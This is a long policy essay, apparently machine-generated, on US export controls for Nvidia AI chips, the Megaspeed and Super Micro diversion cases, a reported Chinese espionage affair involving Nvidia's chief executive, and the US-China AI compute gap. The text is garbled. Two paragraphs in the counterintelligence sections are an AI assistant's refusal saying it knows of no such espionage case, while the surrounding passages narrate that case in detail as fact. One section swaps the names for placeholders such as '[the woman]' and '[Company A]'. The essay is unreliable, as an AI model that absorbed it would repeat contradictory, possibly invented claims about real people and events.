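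Congress would have trouble using that power. A joint resolution has to pass both chambers, and if the president vetoes it, overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never used it successfully. When it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. A president who wanted to license H200s would probably succeed too, but he would have to tell Congress first and defend the sale in public.

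The ban on Blackwells would have more legal force, because no official could waive it. It would change little at first, since the administration does not license Blackwells for China now, but it would keep this president from allowing such licenses for a year and a half.

Castro objects that buyers and sellers would face political uncertainty even over transactions that meet every existing requirement. That uncertainty is real, but they already face it. Since April 2025, the executive branch has blocked Nvidia's sales to China, reversed the block and relaxed restrictions. A fixed 30-day wait might be easier to plan around. And if Congress can rarely muster the votes to block a sale, the bill would be a weak check on the president but not a grave threat to commerce. Critics and supporters both tend to exaggerate this part of the bill.

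The act has little to do with diversion because it regulates sales for which someone applies for a licence, and smugglers don't apply. More than half the chips Megaspeed imported were Blackwells, which were already banned from export to China.

### BIS and its inspectors

Each of these bills would give BIS more work. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2025. The administration asked for roughly 50% more for 2026, and Congress approved part of the increase. The servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks in spring 2025 were worth more than two and a half times BIS's budget for that year. In their 2025 report on smuggling, Grunewald and Fist found that BIS had one export control officer, the official who carries out checks abroad, for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

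The November rule has probably made the shortage of licensing staff at BIS worse. The agency must now decide on every shipment of advanced chips to five countries, two of which are among the world's busiest markets for new data centres. If it doesn't get more staff, it can either approve applications without much scrutiny or keep honest buyers waiting for months.

More staff would help at several stages of enforcement. Analysts could buy the trade data that The New York Times used to find the Malaysian subsidiary's purchases, and look for companies that import far more hardware than their buildings can power. More officers in the region could visit a site twice, the second time unannounced. More agents could shorten cases like English's, in which the charges came nearly two and a half years after the order.

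Congress is also considering a bill that would provide a cheaper source of information. As introduced, it would pay people who report export-control violations a share of the resulting fines. FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) records that the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. The House has not acted on it. The Super Micro scheme, as prosecutors describe it, required brokers, warehouse workers, a logistics firm and somebody to set up thousands of dummies, and any of them might have reported it for a reward.

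More funding would not make BIS's agents more independent. BIS had agents on the Megaspeed case in 2025, but according to Bloomberg, they had less freedom to pursue it after Nvidia's general counsel called their superior. Hiring more agents would not have changed this, because they would have had the same superior.

### The Megaspeed pattern, step by step

Following one batch of chips makes the measures easier to compare. A Singaporean company orders the chips and installs them in Malaysia, as Megaspeed did with much of its hardware. The chips are then either sent to China, as investigators suspect happened in Megaspeed's case, or kept in Malaysia to serve Chinese customers, as in Megaspeed's known business.

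| Step | Chip Security Act | Remote-access control | AI OVERWATCH Act (licences and sales ban) | More BIS staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to the Singaporean firm | Attaches a duty to verify location, but does not block the sale | No effect | No effect, as Singapore is not a country of concern | Closer look at the buyer and its owners |
| Installation in Malaysia | Confirms the location once the chips are running | No effect | No effect | Site visits |
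| Onward shipment to China | Raises an alarm when the chips go silent, if Commerce chooses pings | No effect | Bans a shipment that is already illegal | Investigation and charges |
| Rental to Chinese users | No effect, because the chips are where they should be | Can require a licence | No effect | Checks on customer records |

At the first step, the most important measure is a licence requirement that Congress did not write. Since 16 November the seller has needed a licence for this sale, so BIS can refuse it or attach conditions, such as pings or a list of customers. Now that Megaspeed is on the Entity List, BIS would normally refuse. A new company with the same backers and no record would be more likely to get a licence, so it is important to have staff who can find out who owns it.

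If the chips go on to China, the Chip Security Act is the only one of the three bills that adds anything. Location pings would not have prevented the shipment, but sellers would have learned within weeks that something was wrong. Under inspections or attestations, they might never have found out. The act's reporting duty would help less than it appears to in this case. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after trouble over inspections, and a reporting duty might have obliged it to tell BIS why. But BIS had already asked for its sales records in May, so it had little need for the report.

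If a Chinese laboratory rented chips in Malaysia and trained its next model on them remotely, a location ping would detect no violation because the chips would still be in Malaysia. Only a remote-access control would address the rental. Warren's summary of the bills at the hearing covered sending chips to China, sending chipmaking machines there, and tagging chips, but did not mention renting them.

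If Megaspeed's chips never left Southeast Asia, regular ping responses from 136,000 of them would also have shown that, and the company could have avoided much of the suspicion it has faced since 2024.

### Does Megaspeed prove the case?

RealClearPolitics' *Megaspeed Proves Congress Must Act on Chip Security* (2026) summarises Michael Groen's argument in RealClearDefense that smuggled chips give Chinese rivals American technology they can't build themselves, and that American leadership in AI depends on securing the chips. The Washington Examiner relied on two criminal cases to argue much the same in April, months before newspapers reported Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang.

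Nobody has shown in court that Megaspeed diverted any chips. If it only rented them out, the case supports a remote-access law and is irrelevant to chip security as the bill uses the term. Still, the US government spent two years unable to say where $4.6 billion worth of controlled hardware was. That is a good reason to want verification, whatever turns out to have happened to the chips.

The Super Micro case supports the bill better than English's case, the other one the Examiner cites. Dummies could not have answered a signed request, so pings would have exposed the alleged fraud in the Super Micro case, which a walk through the warehouse did not. In English's case, no chips were delivered because the seller and the chipmaker got suspicious. Location verification begins after delivery, so it would have made no difference there. That case instead supports requiring sellers to ask questions.

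Castro, who prefers targeted enforcement to new restrictions, thinks the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act go further than the remote-access bill. But targeted enforcement works only if BIS knows which shipments to target, and in the Super Micro case, inspectors allegedly missed evidence that was right in front of them. Of the three bills, the Chip Security Act fits Castro's approach best, because a list of chips that have stopped responding would help a small agency decide where to send its one officer.

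His position on the AI OVERWATCH Act is stronger. Whatever the Act's merits as China policy, someone concerned only with diversion has little reason to support it, apart from the remote-access language its sponsors have added.

Others would rather Congress considered these proposals separately from the defence bill. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a column by a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argues for a defence bill without provisions that could harm the AI chip industry. The procedural concern is reasonable, because members can't vote against a chip provision they dislike without voting against the whole bill. But the proposals have had some scrutiny and appear to have support in the House. Committees there approved all three over the past year, and the one that reached the floor got 369 votes.

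Critics such as Scissors and Wong, who accuse Washington of protecting loopholes, have more reason to worry about the bills' details. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce choose between a ping and a signed promise, and the Remote Access Security Act would let it decide whether to control renting at all. If the department wanted to be lenient, it could comply with both and change very little. Congress could prevent this by writing a minimum requirement into the law, such as that a chip must answer a signed request within 30 days of delivery and every week after that. But engineers would then have to use that method until Congress amended the law.

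## Would better counterintelligence have prevented the case?

Counterintelligence, unlike the bills before Congress, deals with people rather than chips. In this case it seems to have failed at a simple step, because apparently nobody told Nvidia that its chief executive was seeing a suspected Chinese agent. US officials had suspected Alice Huang for months before the story came out. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said the company trusted that the government "would have notified us" of any genuine threat, according to *Nvidia Board Reportedly Moves to Remove CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

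### Who knew

If the reports are right, President Trump knew long before Nvidia did. Frank Figliuzzi, a former head of counterintelligence at the FBI, writes in *The Nvidia Honeypot* (2026) that Trump was briefed about a year before the scandal. Trump reportedly chose to do nothing (Shanklin 2026, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target*). Revell (2026) reports in *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Alice Huang met Jensen Huang several times while American agencies had her under surveillance. Jensen Huang travelled to China with Trump in 2026.

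Jensen Huang says he learned of the suspicion from The New York Times, according to *FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026). Rizzo's statement implies, without quite saying so, that no agency had told the company either. *Republican wants FBI and CIA answers before questioning Nvidia chief* (NPR, 2026) reports that Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican and former FBI agent, wanted to know what the FBI and CIA knew and whether anyone had warned Huang. Jan Goldman, who teaches at The Citadel, a military college, asks in *I'm a counterintelligence expert, and I'm wondering why the FBI and CIA* (2026) why the agencies didn't step in and why Congress isn't investigating that. Neither Fitzpatrick nor Goldman has had a public answer.

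I don't know of an espionage case involving Jensen Huang, so I can't write about whether better counterintelligence would have prevented it. US officials have reportedly investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped Chinese companies evade export controls, but that inquiry concerns smuggling. I could write a paragraph on whether better enforcement would prevent chip smuggling, or on the case you have in mind if you share a source.

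### What the rules require

Rizzo's trust had little basis in the rules. A 2015 directive gives American intelligence agencies a duty to warn, but only of threats of killing, serious injury or kidnapping. A 2013 executive order also directs agencies to share reports of cyber threats with the companies that hackers are targeting. No public rule requires them to tell a company that a foreign intelligence service may be cultivating one of its executives. The FBI can offer the executive a "defensive briefing", but it decides whether and when to do so.

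Such briefings can work. In 2015, FBI agents told Representative Eric Swalwell that they suspected Christine Fang, a Chinese woman who had raised money for his campaign, of working for the MSS. He cut off contact with her.

The agencies may have had good reasons to treat Huang differently. A man in a relationship with a suspect might tell her about a warning, and she would then change how she communicated. The agencies may also have been unsure whether he was a victim or a participant. They could have avoided both problems by telling an independent director that the company should treat contact with Alice Huang as a risk, without sharing any intercepts.

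In a note on Substack, Curlee (2026) writes that when a foreign service targets someone, the FBI usually questions the person and secures their devices, and the intelligence agencies assess the damage. She writes that Huang testified that the FBI had never questioned him, and that Nvidia still has his devices. She concludes that someone ordered investigators not to look. That doesn't follow, because they may have avoided him to keep an inquiry secret. According to Tangermann, CBS News reported on 6 December that the FBI is investigating whether Alice Huang broke the Foreign Agents Registration Act, the main law against undisclosed foreign agents. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for leaving the devices with Nvidia, at least since late October, when the suspicion became public.

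### What a warning could have changed

A warning would probably have come too late to prevent the affair, which began before [the woman]'s first reported contact with the MSS. Unless the agencies already suspected her by then, they could only have shortened the relationship. That could still have been worthwhile, since a warning in spring 2025 would have come before she called [the executive] from detention in Singapore and before [the company]'s general counsel took up her case with the Commerce Department.

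Better counterintelligence might also have kept her away from his devices. At least once, she had unmonitored access in China to a phone and a computer that held sensitive business information, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Huang told senators two days later that he had not left his devices with her unsupervised. The committee's index to the transcript, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), says only that she "could have had access". Many companies give staff who travel to China a blank laptop and phone and wipe them afterwards, which avoids this risk even if the traveller is hiding something.

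A warning about Alice Huang would have done little about the chips. Megaspeed had bought most of its hardware by the time Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

### The search for other Nvidias

Ashley Deeks and Kristen Eichensehr (2026), law professors at the University of Virginia, argue in *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* that Congress must find out whether there are "other Nvidias", meaning key companies that are at risk of espionage and oblivious to it. In the article, published in the legal journal Lawfare, they also say they want Congress to press both the companies and the executive branch to strengthen their defences.

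There is good evidence that other companies are at risk. On 18 November, prosecutors unveiled charges against Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian accused of spying on employees of a Silicon Valley defence company, which *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) identifies as Palantir. D'iu allegedly followed one woman for nearly 30 miles, tried to photograph screens in coffee shops, and kept a notebook with ten employees' addresses and notes on their strengths and weaknesses. A month before the Nvidia story broke, the FBI targeted an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors accuse of planting a listening device in a conference room. According to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), prosecutors say he was in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family.

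An earlier security concern involved Nvidia's headquarters, where a subsidiary of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, held the prime lease on three buildings until 2024. Invezz (2025) reports that in September 2025 the leaders of the House China committee called this a possible channel for espionage.

Huang was "oblivious", if his testimony is true. He said he didn't know that Chinese intelligence was interested in his technology or that the FBI had publicly warned about Chinese spying, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. FBI officials have given such warnings to industries as far from chips as agriculture, according to the law firm Steptoe.

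Nvidia hired 16 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, compared with 33 at Anthropic and 22 at OpenAI, according to figures Ma cites from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. Nvidia's specialists presumably knew that China was interested in the company, but they had no way of knowing about the affair and perhaps no authority to question the founder about it. Investigators in the kind of inquiry Deeks and Eichensehr want would learn little from the number of security staff, and more from asking whom those staff report to and whether they have ever told a chief executive to stop seeing someone.

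The executive branch has its own weaknesses. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Defense One (2026) in July that counterintelligence had fallen far behind because the fight against terrorism drew resources away after 2001. ITIF (2025) says recent shifts in priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have weakened it further. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they help companies guard against spies, but some executives find the help one-sided. More agents wouldn't necessarily have helped in this case, because the agencies had already found Alice Huang but lacked a rule or the will to tell anyone at Nvidia.

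### What companies can do

General threat briefings already exist. FBI field offices will brief AI developers on the insider threats they face, according to Axios, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes a booklet for technology companies, *Scenarios and Mitigations* (2024). These cost little, but they help only executives who attend the briefings or read the booklet.

Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, recommends teaching executives to recognise signs of manipulation, such as a relationship that moves unusually fast or a new friend who keeps asking about sensitive business or wants to meet influential colleagues. He admits that an executive who is already emotionally involved may refuse to listen, so he also wants other people to have a way to intervene. At Nvidia, the board would have to do this, since everyone else worked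 for Huang. A board could let the company's security chief report directly to the independent directors without the chief executive's permission.

Vetting customers might have done more. In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, the Senate Banking Committee pointed out that existing export regulations may require the company to look into abnormal circumstances around a sale. Desmond Shum later pieced together Alice Huang's history of opaque deals from public records, and Nvidia's staff could have done the same in 2023, when she met their chief executive. They would have found no proof of spying, but would have seen that they were selling scarce chips to a company whose real backers were unclear. This check doesn't depend on anyone admitting to an affair, and it would also have helped against diversion.

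### The duties of defence contractors

Companies that do classified work for the US government have much stricter duties than ordinary companies:

| Matter | Cleared defence contractor | Commercial chip designer |
|---|---|---|
| Background of top managers | The government investigates the senior executive and other key people | The company decides what to check |
| Close foreign relationships | Cleared staff must report them | Staff report them only if company policy says so |
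| Suspicious approaches | The company must tell the government | Voluntary |
| Spying by insiders | A named senior official must run a programme to detect it | Voluntary |
| Customers abroad | Export-control law applies | The same law applies |

These duties might not have caught the affair, because Huang already had the most relevant one. People with a Q clearance, which allows access to secrets about nuclear weapons, must disclose close relationships with foreigners. The Energy Department gave Huang this clearance in 2019, according to a CNN report summarised in *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance* (Dupré, 2026).

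Dupré says he kept his clearance until at least March 2026, while a November CBS report said he still had one then. Either way, he held it during most or all of the affair. He would have had to renew it after five years, in 2024. But between renewals, holders must also report new relationships, so the legal advice he cited about the form would not settle whether he met his obligations. He told the House committees that he didn't recall whether he had disclosed his affairs or received the standard training.

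I don't know of any espionage case involving Jensen Huang, the CEO of Nvidia, so I can't write this paragraph as fact. If you mean a different person with the same name, a source would let me work from the record. If the report is fiction, I can write the paragraph about an invented executive. I could also write about how well counterintelligence protects American AI chips, using documented cases.

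Huang's clearance also doesn't show that the contractor rules covered all of Nvidia. *A Security Clearance, a CEO, and Unanswered Questions* (Cash, 2026) explains that a person's clearance, a company's eligibility for classified work and access to particular secrets are decided separately. A large company can put its classified work in a subsidiary and keep the rest of its business outside the rules.

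Congress could extend some, but not all, of the duties to companies like Nvidia. With narrow exceptions, only American citizens can get a security clearance, and Nvidia employs engineers all over the world. Requiring clearances for everyone who works on its best chips would force it to remove many of the people who design them. A narrower law could require a few senior executives to disclose close relationships with anyone at a major customer or supplier, and the company to tell the FBI about suspicious approaches.

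The government could also write these duties into contracts. Nvidia has worked with the government on supercomputers for years, but this is a small part of its business, and it could decline the contracts if the conditions were onerous. Nvidia would find it harder to give up export licences. BIS could, for instance, license a large sale only if the seller had an independent security officer.

### Cost and privacy

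Cost is a weak objection for Nvidia. Most counterintelligence jobs at AI companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000, so this year's 16 recruits cost it perhaps $3 million to $8 million a year. At the rate of its October quarter, Nvidia takes in $8 million in about nine minutes. A start-up with 30 employees can't afford even one specialist, so a law would need a threshold based on size or technology.

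Spying can also be very expensive for the victim. The 40% fall in revenue that Galloway cites matches the findings of a study by the economists Andrew Kao and Karthik Tadepalli. *The name is Spy, Corporate Spy* (Klement, 2026) reports that Kao and Tadepalli found no such fall at companies that spies had not exploited, a comparison Galloway leaves out. Klement is puzzled that businesses hardly respond to losses on this scale.

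One explanation is that the damage comes slowly. Lyons (2026) told a Senate committee in April that senior executives watch quarterly earnings, while espionage can be a five-year problem. Lyons said they treat defence against the MSS as a compliance issue. ODNI's *Economic Espionage* also cites cost and shareholder pressure as causes. If Lyons and ODNI are right, companies won't do enough voluntarily, which strengthens the case for a legal duty.

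Privacy is a more serious objection. A rule about foreign relationships makes people tell their employer, and perhaps the government, about their sexual relationships. A foreign intelligence service could also steal the records. In 2015, the US government discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people. Records of chief executives' affairs would be even more useful for choosing whom to blackmail. Companies could reduce the danger by recording only that a conflict exists and how they dealt with it, and by requiring disclosure only from people who could do serious damage.

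### Suspicion of Chinese employees

Companies under pressure to find spies may start distrusting employees with Chinese names. The main reason to take this risk seriously is the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and was meant to fight economic espionage. MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases with 148 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges of economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. By late 2021, prosecutors had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. That share was low partly because many defendants were abroad and out of reach.

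Many of the weakest cases in the China Initiative were against academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese ties on official forms. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. New disclosure rules for companies could lead to similar cases, because forms are easy to get wrong and an investigator who already suspects Chinese employees will look hardest for mistakes on theirs. When Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, ended the initiative, he said he had found no bias in the Justice Department's decisions but that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias.

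The initiative also frightened people the United States wanted to keep. In a survey by Yu Xie and colleagues, published in 2023, 72% of scientists of Chinese descent at American universities said they didn't feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group helped run the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. Still, it would be a considerable loss if even a much smaller share left. Hannas and Chang warn that security measures must preserve the talent that American technology depends on.

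Screening by background also catches very few spies relative to the number of innocent people it flags. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees with relatives in China and two of them are passing on secrets. If a check flags both spies and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the security staff will have 102 suspects, of whom 100 are innocent.

Supporters of closer monitoring can point to real cases. The Cipher Brief describes a researcher at a large American company who resigned, saying she needed to help family in China. Monitoring then showed that she had been in regular contact with Chinese government agents and had been taking sensitive information. But her contacts and her handling of the data exposed her. Her stated reason for leaving was not evidence of spying, since many people go home to look after their parents.

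The defendants in the [Company A] and [Company B] cases are accused of working with Russians and a Saudi, so a company that watched only its Chinese staff would have missed both cases. It would also have missed the affair at [Company C], unless it was willing to question [the executive], who was born in Taiwan, because of his ancestry. A rule about relationships with customers would have applied to him regardless of where he or [the other person] came from.

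## Would tighter controls hurt China more than the United States?

Even when supporters and opponents of new restrictions agree about how China gets American chips, they disagree about whether cutting off the supply would be wise. They predict different responses from Chinese developers and chipmakers.

### Two predictions

Supporters of tighter controls expect them to slow Chinese AI:

1. Chinese developers lose some of the Nvidia chips they now buy, smuggle or rent.
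2. Chinese chipmakers can't replace them, because they lack the machines to make chips that are as good, or as many.
3. Developers run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers.
4. Chinese AI falls further behind, including systems the Chinese military could use.

Opponents expect American firms to lose a market and gain a rival:

1. Nvidia loses its Chinese customers.
2. Those customers buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and rewrite their software to suit.
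3. The Chinese firms spend the extra revenue on better chips, while Nvidia has less to spend than it would have had.
4. Eventually they compete with Nvidia in other countries too, and Washington has nothing left to withhold.

Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, is a prominent advocate of the slowdown argument. An article on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki contrasts his view that computing power is one of the few choke points America still controls with Jensen Huang's view that the country that uses AI most widely will lead. But running AI for hundreds of millions of people also takes chips, so Huang's point helps his case less than it seems to.

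Huang also makes the lost-market argument. Fortune (2025) reports that after Washington blocked H20 sales in April 2025, he told investors that American policy rested on the "assumption that China cannot make AI chips". He called that assumption wrong.

The two sides also count different kinds of harm. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast debate about the H20, Miller distinguished between China becoming richer and becoming more technologically capable. Supporters of tighter controls want to delay China's AI, while opponents mostly fear that America will lose sales. Putting a dollar value on a delay, so that it can be compared with lost sales, requires first deciding how dangerous Chinese AI is.

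### Beijing's limits on American chips

Beijing has been sending customers to Huawei for more than a year. In September 2025, the Chinese government told the country's technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips, according to a report that Mueller cites. This weakens the lost-market argument, which depends on new American restrictions giving Huawei customers it wouldn't otherwise get.

The November 2025 order on state-funded data centres, which Castro mentions, went further. Reuters reported that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel planned purchases, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Limits on H200 purchases followed in January 2026, reportedly with exceptions only in special circumstances, although Castro notes that Chinese companies were very interested in the chip.

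Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the 2025 estimate of chip smuggling, thinks only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Trump allowed the sales in December 2025. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) compares this with the 136,000 Nvidia chips that Megaspeed alone imported. If Congress banned H200 sales now, neither country would lose much.

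Mueller would answer that American controls provoked these limits. He argues that Washington is creating the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers, and he cites the $47 billion state chip fund that China launched in May 2024. The timing partly supports him, since the first American controls on AI chips date from October 2022. However, that fund was the third of its kind, and China set up the first in 2014, so the controls probably sped up an effort that was already under way.

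The consultancy Rhodium Group observed after the H20 reversal in 2025 that keeping China dependent on American technology conflicts with China's mission to end that dependence. If Beijing intends to replace Nvidia anyway, looser controls would bring the company some years of sales but not a lasting market. Pak (2026), in *How Jensen Huang's return as NVIDIA's CEO is going over in China*, reports that Beijing is still weighing whether it wants Nvidia's chips at all.

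### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, so its output is a good guide to whether Chinese firms could replace American chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million from Nvidia. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, does about a seventh as much computing as Nvidia's B300. Because it makes fewer chips and they are less powerful, Huawei produces roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia.

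Huawei depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does for Nvidia. Denser packing takes advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and American controls keep the best ones out of China. Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese-made replacements until after 2030. In the meantime Huawei can make its chips bigger, design them for less precise arithmetic, and connect more of them. Nvidia links 72 chips in one rack at full speed, while Huawei plans systems of 8,192, in which distant chips exchange data more slowly. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, but not in its AI chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to.

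One forecast is that Huawei will probably stay about four years behind until 2030, in both performance and output. This could be too pessimistic about Huawei, which brought its roadmap forward this September. The forecast also assumes that the controls on chipmaking machines stay in place and keep working.

Chinese data centres show the same shortage. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. The estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

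These numbers weaken the second step of the lost-market argument. If SMIC's factories limit how many chips Huawei can sell, more orders won't produce more chips. The extra orders might raise prices and pay for research, but Huawei already has state funding and much of the Chinese market.

The argument is stronger on software. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because a generation of researchers has used them and found their faults. Huawei's tools are less mature, and thousands of engineers with no alternative would improve them faster than money alone. Every leading Chinese laboratory that has to move to Huawei's Ascend chips makes the move easier for the next one, and that effect would outlast any chip shortage.

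### Nvidia computing abroad

Chinese developers keep looking for Nvidia chips abroad, where Beijing's purchase limits don't stop them. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP, as reported by the Russian site ServerNews, put the foreign computing power that China rents at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

By comparison, Somala and Bye rate the Ascend 950 at half an H100, so 1.5 million of them would equal 750,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye rate an older model, the 910C, higher, at 0.76 of an H100, perhaps because Huawei designed the newer chip for less precise arithmetic. If all of this year's chips were 910Cs, they would equal about 1.1 million H100s. Either way, China rents about as much computing power abroad as its leading chip designer will produce in a year.

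The best evidence for the slowdown argument is Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If that is roughly right, controls that ended both smuggling and renting would take away far more computing power than Huawei could quickly replace.

New AI capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If China's total grew at that rate, losing half of it would set the country back by about nine months. But the loss would be gradual, because smuggled chips would keep running and the November rule doesn't cover chips already in Malaysia. At first, tighter controls would mostly slow the growth of China's computing power.

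Moonshot AI, which makes the best Chinese models, may depend on American hardware even inside China. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that show the company renting banned Nvidia servers there from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

### What Nvidia would lose

Customers in mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for 21% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2023 and 13% in the year to January 2025, according to its annual reports. Sales to them still rose, from $5.8 billion to $17.1 billion, because the company grew so fast. The figures are based on where customers are billed, so they leave out chips that Chinese firms use through companies in Singapore or Malaysia.

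The H20 ban cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in one quarter for stock it could no longer sell, Fortune reports. In August 2025, Huang called China a $50 billion opportunity (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*). That was his estimate of what Nvidia could sell there if both governments let it compete freely, so it doesn't measure what tighter American rules alone would cost.

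The $50 billion would have been 23% of Nvidia's revenue for its 2026 financial year, which *But China?* (O'Byrne, 2026) gives as $215.9 billion. At the rate of the October 2026 quarter, it would be about 11% of a year's revenue. Nvidia more than doubled its quarterly revenue in a year with very few licensed sales of data-centre chips to China. At the $34,000 a chip implied by Megaspeed's imports, the 40,000 H200s were worth about $1.4 billion, or roughly 1% of one quarter's revenue.

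A strict rule on remote access would cost more, because Chinese renters are a growing source of demand. SCMP expects growth of 1.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If the rule prevented all of that growth, and all of it would have run on Blackwell chips, Nvidia would sell 720,000 fewer chips, at 2.5 H100s per Blackwell. The lost sales would be about $24 billion at $34,000 per chip, or $45 billion at $62,500, which the best servers might cost per chip. Nvidia would take in about $540 billion over the same 14 months at its October rate, so it would lose between 4% and 8% of its revenue.

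Even that overstates the damage while chips are scarce, because Nvidia could sell many of them to other buyers. A Malaysian data centre that had planned on Chinese tenants would have more trouble replacing them. If demand for AI computing fell, losing Chinese customers would hurt Nvidia much more, and the lost-market argument would be stronger.

### Retaliation

Neither argument considers that American firms could also suffer if Beijing retaliated. When Washington moved to limit remote access in November, Stuttaford asked whether China would do so. The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia's Jensen Huang comeback doesn't end 'malicious' risks from US* (2026) reports that the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. China's suspension of some curbs on mineral exports was due to end sooner, on 27 November. These minerals include gallium and germanium, which American firms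 use in military electronics and fibre optics.

Nobody can reliably quantify the risk of Chinese retaliation. China has already shown that it can hurt American manufacturers with mineral controls, and a few days' delay in a cheap material can stop an expensive production line. But retaliation would also cost Chinese exporters. Beijing would probably respond less harshly to a rule about data centres in Malaysia than to a new tariff on everything it sells, though this is a guess about Chinese politics that can't be checked against the chip data.

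### What the gap between models shows

Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China. Yet by most measures the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, when they would be years behind if performance depended on chips alone.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, compares models by their scores on an index of many tests. It counts the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well as a given open model and the day the open model's weights were published, which let anyone download and run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, but only because 29 more days had passed. Moonshot had released the model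 in October, before publishing its weights, so the company was less than 64 days behind.

Earlier Chinese models were further behind at release. Raschka estimates that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. The gap narrowed while American controls were in force, which appears to weaken the slowdown argument.

The gap is wider on other measures. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index of general ability. On cybersecurity, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months in July, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on our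 new* (2026) finds that the gap has broadly held since.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Public scores may therefore understate the gap. Raschka adds that American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

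None of these gaps measures chips directly. Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind at release, much further than Kimi. Skill, spending and a company's priorities evidently matter a great deal. 4o4-ai quotes Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, as saying he was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead given the difference in computing power. He argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that the long-run gap depends more on economics than on ability, because only real revenue from AI will pay for the next model.

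Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch, so a small gap between Chinese and American models may reflect successful distillation rather than an adequate supply of chips. If Moonshot did use banned or rented Nvidia hardware, Kimi's scores show how well Moonshot's engineers can use American chips but are little evidence of how good Huawei's chips are.

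A test score also doesn't show how many people a company can serve. Training a good model requires a large cluster for some months, while running it for a whole country requires chips every day. Developers short of chips could still publish one excellent model a year, and the shortage might appear first in slow responses, high prices and limits on use.

Even with a gap of six months, China soon gets the same capability. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Controls that lengthened the gap would give American defenders more time to fix their software, which may be worth a lot, but they would still have to fix it.

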